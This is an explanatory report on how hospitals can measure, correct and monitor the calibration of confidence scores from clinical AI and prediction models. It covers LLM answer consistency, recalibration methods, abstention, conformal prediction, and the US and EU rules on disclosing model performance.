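A model's answers to a repeated question can provide information that its stated confidence lacks. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases, 20 times each. They compared the confidence stated with the first answer, the share of answers that chose the most common option, and a combined score that multiplies an option's share of the answers by its average stated confidence. If 12 of 20 answers are A, with an average stated confidence of 80%, A's combined score is 48% (60% × 80%).

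The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Model | Stated once | Majority share | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Gemini's stated confidence was almost useless for judging whether its answers were correct, while the agreement between its repeated answers was a good guide. For GPT-5 and Claude, a single stated confidence score was informative. Han and colleagues suspect that this was partly luck, because averaging the scores over repeated answers gave a lower AUROC for both models. Agreement can also mislead. GPT-4o usually repeated its answer, but its majority answer was right in only 47% of cases.

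With 94 cases, most differences between the methods could be due to chance, although for Gemini the advantage of agreement over stated confidence is large enough to be convincing. For all four models, the combined score also had a lower ECE than the confidence stated once, partly because multiplying two percentages never gives a result above either of them. This lowers overconfident scores whether or not they are informative. For Claude, ECE fell from 0.340 to 0.192 even though the AUROC was slightly worse. Han and colleagues developed the combined score on these same cases, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

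Repeating a question is also slow. Generating twenty answers for a case took about two minutes with GPT-4o and almost 30 minutes with GPT-5. Sending the queries at the same time would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. Han and colleagues found that about ten answers were enough for stable results.

### Training a model to state better confidence

Developers can also train a model to state a more accurate figure. Senoglu and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions about medical images. For each question they made four versions, with the real image or a black one, and with the original answer options or altered ones. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its confidence. The main part of the training minimises:

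loss = Σ p(v) × (a − v)²

Here a is the share of right answers, and p(v) is the probability the model assigns to stating confidence v. If 7 of 10 answers are right, the loss is lowest when the model always states 70%. Other parts of the training pull confidence towards 50% unless there is good reason for another value, lower it when removing the image makes the answers worse, and discourage changes to the answers themselves.

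The table shows results for MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, after training on 4,000 questions from the OmniMedVQA set. The last column, calculated here from the published accuracies, is the Brier score the trained model would get if it stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Test set | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after | Brier score after | Brier score of a constant figure |
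|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 | 0.111 | 0.157 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 | 0.243 | 0.249 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 | 0.257 | 0.179 |

On new questions from the set used in training, the stated confidence became a very good guide to which answers were right, even though ECE got slightly worse. Accuracy also rose, from 70.5% to 80.5%, so the model had learned more than how to state its confidence. On PMC-VQA, the stated confidence was only slightly better than giving every answer the same figure.

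On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, ECE fell by more than two-thirds, but the model's confidence still did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The model was right only 23% of the time, and training had mostly made it less confident about everything. None of the other methods Senoglu and colleagues tried on this set did meaningfully better than chance. They tested only small models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and used multiple-choice questions, which are easier to calibrate than free-text diagnoses.

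*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) applies similar training to written reports. Before training, raising the confidence threshold from 6 to 10 out of 10 increased the paper's measure of factual precision only from 42.6% to 44.7%. After training, it increased from 47.1% to 64.2%, but only 53 outputs had a confidence of 10, and over a third of their content was still wrong.

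Training a model to state its confidence can also leave it with too few distinct scores. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, a method called RLCR produced only scores at the two ends of the scale. The paper's own method, DualRead, gave each of the 1,061 questions a different score. A hospital needs some variation in scores to set a threshold, but the variation is useful only if lower scores go to answers that are more often wrong.

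### Thresholds on a nearly constant score

Suppose a hospital asks a doctor to review every AI diagnosis with a confidence below 90%. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, 700 are right and 300 are wrong, and the model states at least 90% for 62% of the right ones and 58% of the wrong ones:

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 434 | 174 | 71% |
| Below 90% | 266 | 126 | 68% |

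The doctor reviews 392 diagnoses and has the chance to correct 126 errors. The other 174 errors are labelled as high confidence and go through without review. A random selection of 392 diagnoses would have included about 118 errors.

Rescaling methods such as temperature scaling could lower the stated figures to about 70%, which would show the hospital that this model needs frequent checking. But two diagnoses with the same score before rescaling would still have the same score afterwards, so rescaling would not help the doctor find the errors. Likewise, if Gemini's stated confidence had been 56% for every heart tracing, its Brier score would have improved from 0.400 to about 0.25, but any threshold would have sent either all the tracings to a doctor or none.

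Even a score that varies a lot can be misleading in the range where a hospital wants to rely on it. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested a model that estimates the probability that a sentence in a radiology report contains an error. The model put 12,377 of 19,513 sentences in the lowest tenth of the scale, with an average probability of 0.4%, but 16.7% of them contained errors. A hospital that skipped review of these sentences would miss about 2,070 errors, almost a quarter of the total. Rescaling the probabilities left the AUROC, a measure of how well the model ranks sentences with errors above those without, nearly unchanged.

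To find more of the errors, the hospital needs information that the score does not contain. The same model can sometimes supply it, as Gemini did when it answered the ultrasound cases repeatedly. Otherwise it has to come from another test, another model or a doctor who reviews the case without relying on the stated confidence.

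## How can a hospital correct a score and keep it correct?

A hospital that knows its patients' outcomes can correct probabilities that are too high, too low or too extreme. Most methods convert each score into a new one with a formula that keeps patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. The methods differ in how many numbers the hospital has to estimate, which largely determines how many patients it needs data from.

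### Shifting every score

The simplest correction adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds:

logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) + a

If the hospital differs from the place where the model was built only in prevalence, a is the log-odds of disease at the hospital minus the log-odds where the model was built. The hospital can calculate it from the two prevalences alone. If prevalence is 10% where the model was built and 2% at the hospital, a is about −1.7.

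Otherwise the hospital can estimate the constant a from its own outcomes. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, did this by fitting a logistic regression that kept the old log-odds fixed and let only the constant change. The average predicted risk then equals the observed rate.

Even a model that is badly wrong can be worth correcting. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) cites APACHE III-j, an American model that estimates the risk of death in intensive care. The model overestimated the risk for Japanese patients by more than twofold, and recalibrating it with Japanese data improved its predictions.

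A shift does not correct predictions that are too extreme, because it leaves their spread on the log-odds scale unchanged. A shift will usually be insufficient for a model developed on a small sample, because the model is probably overfitted, according to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*.

### Changing the spread

Logistic recalibration, which is closely related to Platt scaling, estimates two numbers:

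logit(new probability) = α + β × logit(old probability)

This is the same equation that measures the calibration slope, but here the hospital uses it to change the scores. The hospital fits the equation to data from its own patients and applies it to later patients. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes the original form of Platt scaling, which uses the model's raw output instead of the log-odds of the original score. A hospital could therefore use Platt scaling to turn a suspicion score out of 100 into a probability, if the log-odds of disease rise in a roughly straight line with the score.

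Temperature scaling changes only the spread:

logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) / T

With T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old odds. A stated 90% has odds of 9, which become 3, or 75%. A stated 60% has odds of 1.5, which become about 1.22, or 55%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling the simplest way to correct overconfident neural networks and often the most effective. It is Platt scaling with no shift, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out, so the hospital estimates one number instead of two.

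The table applies three corrections, with invented values, to the same scores:

| Old score | Shift: a = −1 | Logistic: α = −1, β = 0.5 | Temperature: T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 11% | 25% |
| 60% | 36% | 31% | 55% |
| 90% | 77% | 52% | 75% |

When there are two possible answers, temperature scaling with a temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. A temperature of 2, for example, raises a 10% risk to 25%. If the disease is rare and the model already overestimates its risk, this could make most patients' scores less accurate.

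Temperature scaling keeps the same top diagnosis for each patient. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, it can still change which of two patients has the higher top score, because the rescaled score also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread across the other diagnoses.

Neither method can correct a calibration curve that bends in several places, and logistic recalibration can be unstable with few patients. None of these formulas can separate two groups of patients who have the same score but different risks, because that requires a correction that uses the group as well as the score.

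### Fitting a staircase

Isotonic regression fits a step function to the outcomes without assuming a formula. The function never decreases as the score rises, and it is the one with the smallest squared error. The hospital sorts patients by score. Wherever a higher-scoring group has a lower rate of disease than the group below it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined rate of disease.

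Suppose four groups of 100 patients, ordered from the lowest scores to the highest, contain 4, 12, 8 and 30 sick patients. The third group has fewer sick patients than the second despite its higher scores, so both groups are given their combined rate of 10%. The corrected probabilities for the four groups are then 4%, 10%, 10% and 30%.

Isotonic regression can correct a calibration curve of almost any shape, as long as higher scores mean higher risk. However, it follows chance patterns in small samples. If the three highest-scoring patients all happened to be sick, the top step would be 100%, and every future patient with such a score would get a probability of 100%. The method also gives everyone on a step the same corrected score, and these new ties can change the AUROC slightly.

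### Refitting the model

The methods described so far change only the model's output. Refitting re-estimates each predictor's weight, so it can change the ranking of patients.

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* compares logistic recalibration with refitting for a fertility treatment model. Recalibration multiplied every coefficient of the original model by about three-quarters. The coefficient for injecting sperm directly into the egg, instead of using standard IVF, fell from 0.216 to 0.161. Refitting reduced it to −0.006, so the type of treatment no longer had much effect on the prediction. Recalibration could not have removed this predictor's effect and kept the others, because it scales all the coefficients together.

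Updating a model can improve its calibration without clearly improving how well it ranks patients by risk. *Effect of model updating strategies* tested diabetes models in South Africa, and adjusting the intercept and slope improved their calibration. Refitting raised one model's AUROC, which measures ranking, only from 0.58 to 0.62 in validation, and the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped.

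Refitting needs the most data because each coefficient is another number to estimate. It also needs access to the model's inputs and structure, which the buyer of a commercial tool may not have. A heavily revised model then has to be tested as if it were new. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* gives this as the reason for changing only the intercept and slope instead of adding predictors.

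### From a silent run to live alerts

A hospital could put these methods to use in seven steps:

1. Run the model silently on live data. A test on old records can flatter a model, because they may contain results that had not yet arrived when the doctor had to decide.
2. Collect outcomes under one written definition of the disease, for patients with low scores as well as high ones.
3. Plot calibration for all patients, then for subgroups chosen in advance, such as age groups, wards or makes of scanner.
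4. Apply the simplest correction that brings the curve close to the diagonal. If the subgroups' curves differ, the correction has to include the subgroup.
5. Set the threshold from the harm and benefit of the action, and check that staff can handle the resulting number of alerts.
6. Freeze the correction and the threshold, and test both on later patients instead of the ones who determined them.
7. Switch on the alerts and monitor the scores, the outcomes and what clinicians do.

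*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats earlier advice to measure how a model performs on the new patients before updating it. A hospital that skips this step cannot tell whether the update helped.

HealthITAnalytics' *AI Models Accurately Predict Clinical Risks in Multiple Hospitals Using Live Data* describes a study of models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury in three hospitals. The models did about as well on live data as on old records, but much worse when the researchers used one hospital's model at another. The researchers credited the good results to calibration with each hospital's own data. But they had also trained a separate model for each hospital, so it is unclear how much rescaling the scores would have helped on its own.

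Clinicians at one of these hospitals left 134 comments on kidney injury alerts. They called 34.3% of the predictions useful and 27.6% false alarms, and in 38.1% of cases they already knew about the risk. The hospital would not have learned that last figure from a silent run, yet it directly affects how much an alert can help.

### How many cases are enough

Published advice on sample size specifies numbers of patients with and without the event, because a large sample with few events provides little information about high scores. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a preference for more than 250 events and 250 non-events. At the Boston sepsis rate, 100 events would require about 3,000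 hospital stays. Plotting a separate curve for each subgroup requires similar numbers in each.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept 100 events and 100 non-events as a starting point for estimating AUROC and the calibration slope, and 200 of each for a calibration curve. But they prefer to calculate the sample size for each model, because precision also depends on how its predictions are distributed. For that calculation, the hospital has to supply the expected event rate, the expected AUROC and the spread of the scores, and decide how wide a confidence interval it can accept.

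In a small sample, a well-calibrated model can look miscalibrated by chance. In 100 simulated studies of a COVID-19 model, each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, and the model was perfectly calibrated by design. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 60% to 100%. Among those with a predicted risk below 5%, it ranged from 0 to about 30%. A hospital that recalibrated on one of these samples could easily have made a correct model worse.

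These figures are for testing a model. Riley and colleagues do not cover how many patients a hospital needs to update one, and that number must depend on the updating method.

### What a small hospital can do

A hospital with 1,000 stays and 33 sepsis cases a year cannot draw a reliable calibration curve, but it can estimate a shift. The 95% confidence interval for the shift, *a*, would extend about 0.35 in each direction, or slightly more. A corrected risk of 10% could then mean a true risk of about 7% to 14%. This is imprecise, but it would still be a large improvement if the original scores were twice as high as they should be.

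Hospitals that use the same tool, definition of disease and kind of record could also pool their patient data to estimate the slope, and each could then estimate its own shift. A regional service could do the statistics for all of them, which would help those without an analyst. Pooling is risky when the hospitals' patients or practices differ, because the combined curve may be wrong for every hospital.

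Elayan and colleagues simulated this problem in 2,592 scenarios. They varied the amount of local data and how much the outside patients differed from the local ones in characteristics, event rate and the strength of each predictor. Using outside data generally improved the predictions. Updating only the intercept worked badly when the predictors had different effects in the two populations. Updating the slope as well gave less stable calibration. The most consistent method gave more weight to outside patients who resembled the local ones.

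That result is encouraging for small hospitals, but the simulation covered only logistic regression models. The weighting method, which comes from earlier work by Elayan, also requires individual patients' data from outside the hospital, whereas a hospital can shift a vendor's scores without any outside records.

### Monitoring when alerts change the outcome

A correction can become outdated when patients, equipment or treatment change. QRISK's developers update it every year for this reason. But a fixed schedule is not always best. Elayan and colleagues cite a kidney injury model that did worse when researchers rebuilt it each year from the previous year's data. It did better when they monitored it, chose among several kinds of update and kept using older data.

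Monthly results are noisy. A hospital that expects ten sepsis cases a month could see anywhere from about 4 to 17 by chance, so its observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio could range from 0.4 to 1.7 even if the model hasn't changed. It would do better to combine several months of results than to react to a single month.

Live alerts create a harder problem because treatment that prevents the event makes correct scores look too high. One sign of this effect is a drop in events only among patients above the threshold. In an invented example, alerts fire at a score of 25. During the silent run, 9% of patients just below the threshold and 11% of those just above it developed sepsis. A year after the alerts went live, the rates were 9% and 6%. The rate fell only among patients with alerts, which suggests that the alerts work. If both rates had fallen by a third, a change in the patients or the model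 would be a more likely explanation. The comparison needs many patients close to the threshold, and it fails if doctors can see the score and also treat patients just below the threshold.

A hospital that introduces alerts ward by ward, in random order, can make a stronger comparison, because the remaining wards show what happens without alerts. After the rollout, it can still monitor measures that treatment affects less, such as the distribution of patients' first scores, the share of patients with missing blood tests and the number of alerts per 100 admissions. These measures change quickly when a data feed breaks or a new scanner is introduced, but they do not show whether a predicted risk of 30% is still accurate.

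When a tool detects existing disease, such as a haemorrhage already on a scan, its alerts cannot prevent the disease, but they can determine who gets a second look. If nobody checks the scans without an alert, missed cases stay unknown and the tool seems better than it is. A radiologist could estimate how many cases the tool missed by rereading a random sample of those scans.

### Referring uncertain cases to a person

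A tool that abstains withholds its answer when its confidence is low, and a person takes over. Abstention does not correct the score, and it helps only if the tool is wrong more often when its confidence is low.

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, developed such a system for a language model that looks for disorders in medical reports. It measures confidence as twice the distance between the probability and 50%:

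confidence = 2 × |p − 0.5|

A probability of 95% gives a confidence of 0.9, and one of 60% gives 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.4, the system would send a person every report with a probability between 30% and 70%. It also passes on the model's probability and its reasons for and against the disorder. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians saw only a message that the model had deferred to them, and they missed more treatments than they did without AI.

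Measuring distance from 50% suits a question such as "what does this report say?" better than it suits a clinical decision. If a test is worthwhile once the risk reaches 10%, a patient with a 12% risk is a close call, but the formula gives a confidence of 0.76, so the tool would decide alone. A hospital that wants to review close decisions should measure the distance from its action threshold instead.

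Sometimes the best response to low confidence is to collect more information. *AI-driven label-free Raman spectromics for intraoperative spinal tumor assessment* (Reinecke, Müller and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a tool that identifies spinal tumours from tissue images during surgery. If the tool's confidence is below 0.77, the surgeon should take another sample or image. This advice is plausible because accuracy was 64% when the image contained 50 to 99 usable patches of tumour and 95% when it contained 300 or more. But the researchers derived the cut-off from the same 44 patients they used to test the tool, so it needs to be tested on new patients.

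### A 60% cut-off for brain haemorrhage

Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, tested a Siemens prototype on 2,960 head scans from the University Hospital of Würzburg. The prototype detected 294 of 314 haemorrhages and raised 101 false alarms. Its confidence score runs from 50% to 100% and combines the distance from the decision threshold with an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

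The researchers tried cut-offs from 55% to 100% and chose 60%. AUROC rose from 0.797 to 0.865, and missed haemorrhages fell from 20 to 16. Radiologists would have had to review another 73 scans (2.46% of the total), or about 18 for each additional haemorrhage found. The extra work seems worthwhile for a condition that can kill within hours.

The rise in AUROC is weaker evidence than it looks. In the results section, the researchers report the higher figure for scans with confidence above 60%, which suggests that they left out the uncertain scans, but according to the methods section they counted those scans as positive. If they left them out, some of the improvement comes from testing the tool on easier scans.

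The AUROCs are also inconsistent with the other results. A score that detects 93.6% of haemorrhages and gives false alarms in 3.8% of patients without one must have an AUROC of at least 0.90, regardless of its performance at other thresholds. The reported 0.797 must therefore measure something else, perhaps a ranking of cases by confidence in whichever answer was given.

All the scans came from one model of scanner, and the researchers chose the cut-off on the same scans they used to evaluate it. Tombach and colleagues say other hospitals would have to reassess the cut-off.

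### When abstention makes the results worse

Lechuga López and colleagues found that, for many of the 25 intensive care conditions they studied, withholding uncertain predictions made the remaining ones worse, when it should have improved them. Their main model, MedFuse, combines patient records with chest X-rays. Its average AUROC was 0.739 when it answered every case and 0.705 when averaged over a range of cut-offs for withholding answers. For several rarer conditions, the AUROC of the remaining predictions was close to chance.

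Temperature scaling left the figure at 0.705, as expected. It moves all the probabilities for a condition closer to 50% without changing which are closest, so the tool still withholds the same cases first. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the figure to 0.764, but the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the fall in AUROC to poor calibration on rare conditions. As described earlier, even correct probabilities would fail their measure of calibration. AUROC can also fall when nothing is wrong with the confidence scores. Suppose 950 patients have a 2% risk of a condition and 50 patients have a 50% risk, and a model states both risks correctly. Its AUROC is 0.77. The tool refers the 50 patients to a doctor because their predictions are the uncertain ones. The remaining patients all have the same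 score, so the AUROC falls to 0.5.

Yet the doctor now reviews the 50 patients who include 25 of the 44 cases, which is what a hospital would want. The tool still misses the other 19 cases, calling each of those patients healthy with 98% confidence. Any confidence cut-off that sends them to a doctor will also send the 931 healthy patients with the same score. To judge an abstention rule, a hospital should therefore count the cases of each condition among the patients the tool confidently calls healthy. The study used one dataset from past patients and did not test how doctors would handle the referred cases.

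### Sets of diagnoses with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible diagnoses, built so that the set contains the right one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. A simple version works like this:

1. Take patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use to train the model.
2. For each patient, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
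3. Put these values in order. With 99 patients and a 90% target, take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose value is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. The model gives a new patient probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for pulmonary embolism, 10% for heart failure and 5% for everything else, so the set contains pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. A less certain model would produce larger sets.

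This works even if the probabilities are not calibrated. Sets built this way are guaranteed to contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average, for new patients like those in the calibration sample. The 90% rate is not guaranteed for any individual patient or any particular kind of patient.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested conformal prediction on photographs of seven skin conditions. The prediction sets contained the right answer as often as intended overall, but too often for ordinary moles and too rarely for every other condition, including melanoma. In a hypothetical example, they show how sets that contain the right answer for 90% of patients overall could do so for 92% of white patients, who make up 95% of the sample, but only 62% of Black patients.

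The guarantee also fails when the patients change. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a model to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics, and its prediction sets missed the coverage target at two others. The guarantee also failed when tumours became more or less common. Choosing a new cut-off from 1,000 of the new clinics' images restored the guarantee, so a hospital that uses conformal prediction still has to calibrate locally.

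The method can be nearly useless when there are only two possible answers. A tool could include the correct answer for 90% of patients simply by answering "tumour or no tumour" for them, and give a single wrong answer for the other 10%. Every definite answer would then be wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues therefore object to using single-answer sets to select reliable cases, and recommend methods that directly control the accuracy of a tool's definite answers.

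The size of the calibration sample also matters. The guarantee formally holds for any size, but only as an average over many possible calibration samples, and a hospital usually draws just one. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) aimed for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time, using images of nine kinds of bowel tissue. With samples of ten images, 19% of the calibrations gave sets that contained the right answer less than 85% of the time. With samples of 200 images, no calibration fell that low.

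Simple arithmetic gives almost the same figure. With ten cases and a 90% target, the cut-off is the highest of the ten values. It will be too low to reach 85% if all ten cases come from the easiest 85% of patients, which has a chance of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

Calibrating each group separately can correct some of the unevenness, but it requires more data. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) studied predictions of how Alzheimer's disease will progress, which met the target overall but missed it for high-risk patients. Its corrections, which include pooling data from small groups, restored the target for most of these groups but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital that collects enough cases of a rare disease should consider whether to use them to improve the model instead.

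## What should be reported, and who can require it?

Most of the corrections described so far depend on information that only the tool's developer has. For example, a hospital cannot adjust a score for prevalence unless it knows the prevalence in the developer's calibration data.

### What a hospital needs to know

A hospital needs six pieces of information to interpret a score. The entries in this table describe an invented sepsis tool.

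| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What the number estimates | The probability that sepsis, by the Sepsis-3 definition, begins within 24 hours of admission |
| Population and prevalence | Adults admitted through three city emergency departments in 2025, of whom 10% developed sepsis |
| Calibration plot, with subgroups | One plot for all patients, and separate plots for those under 65 and those aged 65 or over |
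| Results at several thresholds | Per 1,000 patients: at 10%, 400 alerts and 80 of 100 cases found; at 30%, 50 alerts and 30 cases found |
| Default threshold and its reason | 10%, because finding one case is worth up to nine unnecessary nurse checks |
| Last recalibration | March 2026, version 2.1, on 4,000 patients |

A hospital where only 2% of such patients develop sepsis could use the second row to work out that a score of 10% probably means a risk of about 2% there. A hospital with enough staff to follow up only 50 patients could see from the fourth row that it would miss 50 more cases per 1,000 patients than at the default threshold. A hospital that wanted the alert to trigger antibiotics instead of a nurse's check could see from the fifth row that the reason for the default threshold no longer applied.

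The fourth row should also state whether the developer counted patients or individual predictions, because that choice can greatly change the PPV.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

The TRIPOD+AI guideline (2024) lists what researchers should report in studies that develop or test prediction models, and the STARD-AI guideline (2025) does the same for studies of diagnostic accuracy.

TRIPOD+AI recommends reporting most of the information in the table. Researchers should define the outcome, describe the patients and setting, state how they measured calibration, and report performance for key subgroups. If the model sorts patients into classes, they should explain how they chose the thresholds. They should also describe any recalibration. But a paper describes a model at one point in time, so a hospital cannot learn from it when the vendor last recalibrated the version now in use.

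STARD-AI is more useful for a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer, because it focuses on measures such as sensitivity and specificity, which do not test calibration. Like the original STARD guideline, it requires researchers to state the cut-off for a positive result and whether they chose it in advance. This matters in cases like the 60% confidence cut-off for brain haemorrhage, which the researchers chose on the same scans they used to evaluate it.

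In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression and found that 79% did not address calibration. The review came before TRIPOD+AI, so the figure may have improved.

There appears to be no good count of how many AI devices on the US market report calibration. Wu and colleagues examined public summaries for 130 AI devices in 2021 and found that only 17 reported considering performance in demographic subgroups. A summary without subgroup results cannot supply the third row of the table, even if it reports overall calibration.

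Journals can enforce both guidelines on papers, but neither guideline obliges a vendor to give a hospital anything.

### The US disclosure rule of 2024

US vendors of health record software had such an obligation for two years under HTI-1, a rule from ONC (2024) that applied to federally certified products. The rule reached nearly all hospitals because they need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

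From January 2025, vendors had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool they supplied. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists nine categories of attribute. Four of them concerned validity and updating:

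- external validation, including who tested the tool and on which patients
- measures of performance
- ongoing maintenance, including how the vendor monitored validity over time
- the schedule for updates

The other five covered the tool's purpose, its output and developer, its development data, the steps taken to make it fair, and the uses its developer warned against.

A vendor could have complied fully with HTI-1 and still left parts of the table blank. HTI-1 did not specify which measure of validity to report, so a vendor could give an AUROC and omit calibration. If no external validation results were available, the vendor only had to say so. The 31 attributes did not include the default threshold or the reason for it.

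### Why the regulator removed it

On 28 October 2026, ONC published a rule, HTI-5, that removes all the source attributes, effective 28 December 2026. According to the National Law Review, it also removes vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC had planned to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14 after many objections, but it did not make a similar concession on AI.

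ONC gave its reasons in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). Vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at one, or that the requirement had led any hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test an algorithm on local data. In 2024 it had estimated that helping hospitals choose better sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed that such benefits were not appearing.

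ONC also agreed with vendors that the rule was unfair. Certified record vendors had to describe their AI tools, but other companies selling similar tools did not, and ONC had no power to make them. Finally, ONC cited a 2025 presidential order to remove barriers to AI development and vendors' claims that the requirements slowed innovation.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC also said in the final rule that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal anti-discrimination rules. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated savings of $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion in total. These figures cover the whole rule, so they do not show what the AI requirements cost.

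### What hospitals and clinicians objected to

TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the proposal drew more than 6,400 public comments. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the comments on the AI requirements opposed removing them.

The American Hospital Association (2026), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, asked ONC to keep the attributes. Hospitals had told it that this was one of the few standards that gave them information for buying and introducing AI tools. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label that could show whether a tool was likely to produce biased or incorrect results. AMIA (2026), the professional association for medical informatics, objected that ONC's proposal went further than the adjustments AMIA had suggested to earlier rules.

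Hospital and clinician groups also argued that they would now have to check AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Commenters similarly warned that, across the rule as a whole, vendors might start charging extra for features they no longer had to provide. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) quotes ONC's reply that customers probably pay for these features already and may now see what each one costs. ONC also assumes that vendors will spend their savings on innovation instead of lowering prices.

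A low number of views would not show that the 31 attributes were useless. ONC is probably right that few doctors read them during a shift, but a hospital committee needs to read them only when it buys a tool, sets a threshold or reviews an update. The lack of published evidence is unsurprising, because hospitals had had the attributes for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove them.

The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger, because a hospital comparing its record vendor's sepsis model with an outside company's product might get the attributes for only one of them. The Regulatory Review instead proposes keeping the disclosures, making them machine-readable and using them in continuous monitoring. That would make it easier to check a tool's current version, but ONC still could not require it of companies outside its certification programme. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight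 in its next rule, HTI-6, which could appear in draft before the end of 2026.

### The FDA and the EU

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. US law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals, but only if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that reads mammograms is therefore a device. A risk score based on patient records may be exempt, and Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools inside record systems are outside FDA device review.

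FDA guidance from January 2026 broadened the exemption in practice. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change does little to help a doctor who sees a sepsis score of 30 and cannot tell how the model arrived at it, and such a score is a poor fit for the condition about independent review.

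In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on labelling for AI devices. It recommends that makers describe the development data, performance and known limitations, and it includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of this information. The guidance is not binding, so makers can use another approach. The FDA also lets makers get approval in advance for specified future changes. A maker could include recalibration among these changes and then update its scores without a new application each time.

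In the European Union, the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to state the level of accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use. AI that is part of a medical device is generally high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The Act does not specifically require a measure of calibration, so reporting sensitivity and specificity might be enough.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until these duties apply, European hospitals will have to rely on medical device law and their own contracts.

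US anti-discrimination rules require hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Subgroup calibration plots would help hospitals do this, but the rules do not require vendors to supply them.

### Accreditation and contracts

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The voluntary guidance advises hospitals to have a governance structure for AI, check tools for risks and bias, and monitor them once they are in use. If the Joint Commission made the guidance a condition of accreditation, it could require hospitals to record each threshold and the reason for it, whether or not the tool came from a certified vendor.

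Purchase contracts can go further, since the buyer and vendor can agree on any of the items in the table. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing all 31 source attributes into the contract and requiring the vendor to supply them again with every update. For thresholds and calibration, a hospital would have to add its own terms:

- the prevalence in the data used for the latest calibration
- results at several thresholds, with the method of counting
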